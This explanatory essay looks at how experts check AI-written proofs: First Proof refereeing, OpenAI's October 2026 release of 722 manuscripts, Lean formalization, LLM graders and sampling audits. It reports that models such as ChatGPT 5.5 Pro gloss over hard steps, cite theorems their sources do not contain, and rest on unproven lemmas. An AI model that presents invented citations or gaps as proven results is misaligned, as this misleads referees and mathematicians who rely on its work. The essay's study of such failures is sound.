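A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees asked where to draw it, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician from the field had repaired the error or gap. Referees should recommend minor revisions if they would trust the repair without seeing it, and major revisions if they would want to check it. By this test, the missing factor of 2 on the BookOfProofs page calls for a minor revision. The editors asked for major revisions to a solution about von Neumann algebras that one referee thought would take an expert two days to a week to fix.

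A solution could pass even if a journal would have rejected it. The editors told referees to recommend minor revisions or better for any correct and comprehensible proof, however bad its writing or citations. One solution that passed followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it. The editors wrote in their summary that a journal would probably have rejected this solution immediately.

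### What the referees found

Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six. It had several chatbots review and improve answers that came mostly from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. That model passed on five by itself, as did a system from the University of California, Los Angeles. A Princeton system hampered by technical faults passed on one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117, or about $12 each, so even an hour of a referee's time could easily cost more than the solution.

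Three solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, all of which the editors rejected, best illustrate the referees' complaint that models gloss over the hardest steps.

- In a problem about matroids, which generalise the notion of linear independence, the solution was lucid and covered the easy material at length. It then dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph, which appealed to standard arguments and cited important works that had nothing to do with the claim.
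- In a problem about a randomly driven heat equation, the proof needed a certain property to hold everywhere. It cited a theorem that guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. The solution itself had called this the key point.
- In a geometry problem, the solution quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the result in a few lines. The quoted theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and Guth's paper does not contain it.

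Some of these faults take more expertise to find than others. Anyone who opens Guth's paper can see that the theorem is missing, but the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error about the heat equation.

Correct solutions could also be slow to read. All three referees accepted a proof about lattices, but one found its technical arguments so tangled and unmotivated that the proof was difficult to check line by line. Several other solutions proved facts that mathematicians would have taken for granted, so referees had to search for the parts that mattered.

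The disagreements the editors describe are between neighbouring verdicts. For example, one referee called a solution in computability theory essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because of its wording. Experts marking Trojan-Bench's olympiad solutions gave the same score only 58% of the time, but they had eight scores to choose from, compared with the referees' four verdicts.

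The hardest decision concerned another solution to the matroid problem, which relied on a "fact" that does not appear in the literature. The referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. They suspected that the fact was true and spent a lot of time thinking about how to prove it. The editors finally rejected the solution. A gap like this can take more time to referee than an outright error, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a false lemma, whereas a referee who finds a plausible lemma without a proof may try to prove it.

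### Grading without a formal process

First Proof introduced referees because its first batch, in February 2026, went badly without them. Anyone could try any AI system on ten problems for a week and post the results. The batch had no funding or formal grading, only an online message board where mathematicians discussed the solutions. The FAS Current's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) adds that outsiders could not check whether people had helped the models.

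The developers therefore reported their own results. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented attempts at all ten problems and acknowledged that their correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five were probably right but no longer believed one that it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Several others were still under review. Liu notes that a majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. These scores are hard to compare because different people assessed the two sets under different rules.

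The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) raised a similar problem on a smaller scale. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Liu points out that former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while DeepMind's score was officially certified. Former medallists are well qualified to do this, and nothing suggests that they got the score wrong. But when a company arranges its own grading, outsiders have to rely on its account of how strict the graders were.

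Olympiad proofs are also easier to grade than proofs of open problems. Every entry answers one of six problems with known solutions, so graders can agree in advance on how many points to give each step. Graders can't write a marking scheme for an open problem until someone has solved it.

### Searching hundreds of open problems

When a system tries many open problems, most of its answers are likely to be wrong, and someone has to find the few worth having. Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700 Erdős problems, according to Liu.

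If a system wrote one solution for each of 700 problems and only four were correct, an expert would read 175 solutions for each correct one. If an LLM grader that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones screened them first, the expert would read about 19 for each correct one.

A valid proof may not be a new result. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, and the system Aristotle formalized them in Lean. Liu reports that problem 397 had already appeared in China's 2012 IMO selection test. Other problems were open but minor, and were solved with known methods. Lean's kernel can't detect either situation. Someone has to search the literature and check whether the problem as written on a website is the one Erdős cared about.

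### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, from number theory to mathematical physics. Its internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Seventy-eight of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

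Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error in one invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Within days the company had also revised 14 other manuscripts. Buzzard's post on Xena and Liu's notes, both from November, give no higher counts.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%. That figure reflects only errors that someone has found, that were serious enough to require withdrawal, and that OpenAI has acted on. It is weak evidence about manuscripts that no specialist has read closely. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed.

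The share of the release that Lean covers depends on what one counts. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises a story in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalized out of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%. Buzzard counts manuscripts with any Lean code, which make up about 45% of the original 722 and include none of the three that OpenAI withdrew.

Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that impressive in itself and stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more. He has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. By his count, at most about 250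 of the theorems have code that states the main result, fewer than OpenAI's 300.

Someone also still needs to check that the formal statements match the original problems. In October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. A month later, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had answered all four of his questions, though he had no reason to expect failures.

The amount an expert must read varies enormously between papers. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It is 199 pages long, but it has a Lean proof whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. A specialist who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines and have a machine check the proof.

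Another manuscript, on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, gives a 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a rational solution. The argument depends on two other new results from the same release, so a referee who wants to rule out an error must also read those papers or wait for someone else to do so. This matters because one wrong argument can invalidate several papers, as the sign error did with three.

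### How long would the reading take?

The First Proof grading makes a rough estimate possible. With at least two reports on each of 39 solutions, the referees wrote at least 78 reports. Thirty people working for two days make 60 person-days, so the pace was

78 / 60 = 1.3 reports per person-day.

If every solution had received three reports, the total would have been 117 reports and the pace 1.95. The true pace lies between the two estimates, and the table applies both to larger tasks.

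| Task | Reports | Person-days at 1.3 a day | Person-days at 1.95 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports on each of the 722 manuscripts | 1,444 | about 1,100 | about 740 |
| Two reports on each of the 419 manuscripts without a formalized main result | 838 | about 640 | about 430 |
| One report on each of a million training solutions | 1,000,000 | about 770,000 | about 510,000 |

At 250 working days a year, refereeing the whole release at the slower pace would take about four and a half years, and refereeing a million training solutions would take about 3,000 years.

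These figures are probably too low for the release. First Proof's solutions were at most 12 pages long, so 1.3 reports a day is at most about 16 pages a day. At that speed, one report on the 199-page manuscript would take nearly 13 days. If the average manuscript is three times as long as a First Proof solution, the total rises from 1,100 person-days to about 3,300.

The referees had other advantages. Many of them read several solutions to the same problem, so they had to learn the background only once. Their comments often compare a submission with the problem author's proof, so they also knew a correct proof. A referee of a new result has neither advantage. The estimate also leaves out the editors' work and the time spent finding referees.

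The estimate is probably too high for training data, because most training problems are much easier than research problems. Experts in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues needed about 46 minutes for each university-level proof. At that rate, checking a million solutions would take about 380 working years. That is still impractical, especially since reinforcement learning produces new solutions in every round.

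Refereeing the October release is therefore a large but feasible job. At the slower pace, the 30 First Proof referees could do it in about 37 working days each if they knew all the fields involved. But more such releases may follow. At 1.3 reports a day, two reports on a manuscript take about 12 hours of expert work. OpenAI published nearly two manuscripts for each problem, so checking an average result would take about 24 hours, whereas producing it took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. More computing power would speed up production but not the human reading.

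### Letting language models choose what experts read

The expert time an LLM grader can save depends on how many of the proofs are correct. In First Proof's second batch, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, so referees read about 2.3 solutions for each pass. A perfect filter could have reduced that only to one. In a search like the one through 700 Erdős problems, it could have reduced the number per pass from 175 to one. Filtering is therefore most useful in large searches with few successes, and it becomes less useful as provers improve. The best system in First Proof's October batch solved nine of its ten problems.

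A filter that rejects too readily can discard good work, and this is easy to overlook because nobody reads the proofs it discards. Rejecting every OpenAI preprint in which OSVerify found a mistake would have eliminated all 11, although their main conclusions held. The error reports are more useful for guiding a human reader than as grounds for rejection. An expert who receives a specific objection, such as "this theorem holds only almost everywhere", can settle it without reading the rest of the paper.

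A grader's error reports can't replace a full reading when the aim is to certify a proof, because an expert who checks only the reported errors will miss any that the grader missed. The reports are more useful for deciding which proofs to read first and where to start.

### Auditing a random sample

Random samples, which can show how often an LLM grader accepts wrong proofs, would also work for the October release. Suppose a share q of the manuscripts has a fatal flaw, and referees read n of them chosen at random. The probability that all n are sound is approximately

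(1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 5% and n = 60, this is about 4.6%. So if referees read 60 of the 419 manuscripts without a formalized main result and found no fatal flaw, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% were fatally flawed. Two reports on each of the 60 would take about 92 person-days at First Proof's slower pace, a seventh of the time needed to referee all 419.

The calculation assumes that referees find every fatal flaw. If they find only 80%, a sample of 60 papers in which they found none would support an upper limit of about 6% on the rate of flawed papers, instead of 5%. Six flawed papers out of 60 would suggest a rate of roughly 4% to 20%.

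An audit estimates the rate of bad papers but doesn't identify the ones outside the sample. If 5% of the 419 manuscripts were fatally flawed, there would be about 21 of them, but knowing this would tell a mathematician little about whether one particular theorem was safe to use. The sample must also be random. The errors reported so far can't be used to estimate the rate because they come from whichever papers attracted attention.

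For training, developers need a rate. Reading a random sample of 300 accepted solutions at 46 minutes each would take one person about 29 working days, which is feasible.

Random sampling gives every paper the same chance of being checked, however much damage an error in it would do. The paper with the sign error deserved to be checked before others because two more papers depended on it. Four other papers in the release cite the 199-page result on the zeta function. Editors could therefore spend part of the available time on a random sample and the rest on the papers that support the most other results.

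### Formalizing the steps that matter most

Many proofs take too much work to formalize completely, but most of the risk of error often lies in one or two lemmas. In the First Proof problem about weighted sums of random bits, two of the rejected solutions relied on similar pairs of lemmas, which they credited to papers that don't contain them. Referees found an explicit counterexample to one of the lemmas in one solution. In the other solution, even a slightly weaker form of the corresponding lemma would imply a conjecture that is still open. The rest of that solution was straightforward and seemed correct.

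If the systems had been required to supply Lean proofs of just those lemmas, the gap would have shown up as a `sorry` or a missing proof before anyone read the rest. LeanMarathon formalized lemmas for about $4 each, far less than a day of an expert's time costs, but only in areas where it had the background theory or could build it.

Someone also has to choose which lemmas to formalize. Models tend to give the most detail where the mathematics is routine, so if a system chooses, it may formalize the easy parts. An expert could instead mark the steps to formalize after a quick first reading, then return to the paper once the formal proofs are ready. The expert would then have to check that each formal statement matches what the paper needs and that the remaining prose uses it correctly. Paper 194 shows why it should be clear which results have been formally checked. A note that Lean has checked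 Corollary 5.4 but not the main theorem would show a referee where to begin.

### Asking for write-ups that are easier to check

Referees lose time when they have to reconstruct a solution's argument. None of the solutions to the problems about Möbius bands and combinatorial topology had figures, although mathematicians in those fields expect them. One correct solution in combinatorics put all its steps into a single proof instead of separate lemmas. It listed the right references at the end but didn't cite them in the text, which made the proof harder to check.

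Journals and competitions could require a standard form for model-written proofs. Besides numbered lemmas with complete hypotheses, it might include:

- the exact wording and location of every cited theorem, with a line explaining why its conditions hold;
- a list of the steps that are new, with the hardest one marked;
- a statement of which results have formal proofs and which depend on other unrefereed papers.

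Quoting cited theorems word for word would help a great deal, because a program could then check whether the quoted theorem appears in the source. That would have exposed the invented theorem in the geometry problem. Explaining why a theorem's conditions hold might also have drawn attention to the words "almost everywhere" in the theorem about the heat equation.

Instructions alone don't guarantee any of this. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented Guth's theorem even though its prompt required careful lemmas and a complete proof or careful citation of every intermediate statement. A model can also mark the wrong step as the hardest, even when it has no reason to hide the real one. First Proof asked human authors to describe the difficulty of their problems before the test. For the matroid problem, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang predicted that verifying the construction would be harder than finding it, and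 the referees' main objection to one of the rejected solutions concerned such a verification. This information is valuable to a referee, but there may be no human who has it for a newly solved problem.

OpenAI has committed to improving the citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. This would shift work from referees to OpenAI, which can have models revise a paper many times before anyone reads it.

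### Paying referees

Mathematicians usually referee papers without pay, as a service to their own community. They have a less obvious reason to do the same for a company's model. Gilbert reports in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the people who wrote problems for the second batch debated whether they should be paid. They thought of problems as belonging to the community, but a business would normally pay for such valuable data. First Proof gave each referee a modest amount of research funding.

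Money is probably not the main obstacle to checking the October release. The 1,100 person-days would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed $1,000 a day. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about the same, trying 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A developer that can afford to produce the results can also afford to have them refereed. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes about major AI results, which could pay for some of this reading.

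The supply of specialists is harder to increase. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each of ten problems, even though the authors had suggested names. Some fields have only a few people who could judge a new proof quickly, and those people have their own research and students. Higher pay may persuade them to spend more time refereeing, but training another specialist takes years.

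Having developers pay for inspection also creates a conflict of interest, which Gilbert compares to drug companies sponsoring medical research. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI but doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors. Its problem authors promised not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. Referees can't easily favour a sponsor if they don't know which system wrote a proof, but they will know when a single company publishes hundreds of papers under its own name. Even if the company paid, an independent body could choose the papers and referees and publish every report, including unfavourable ones.
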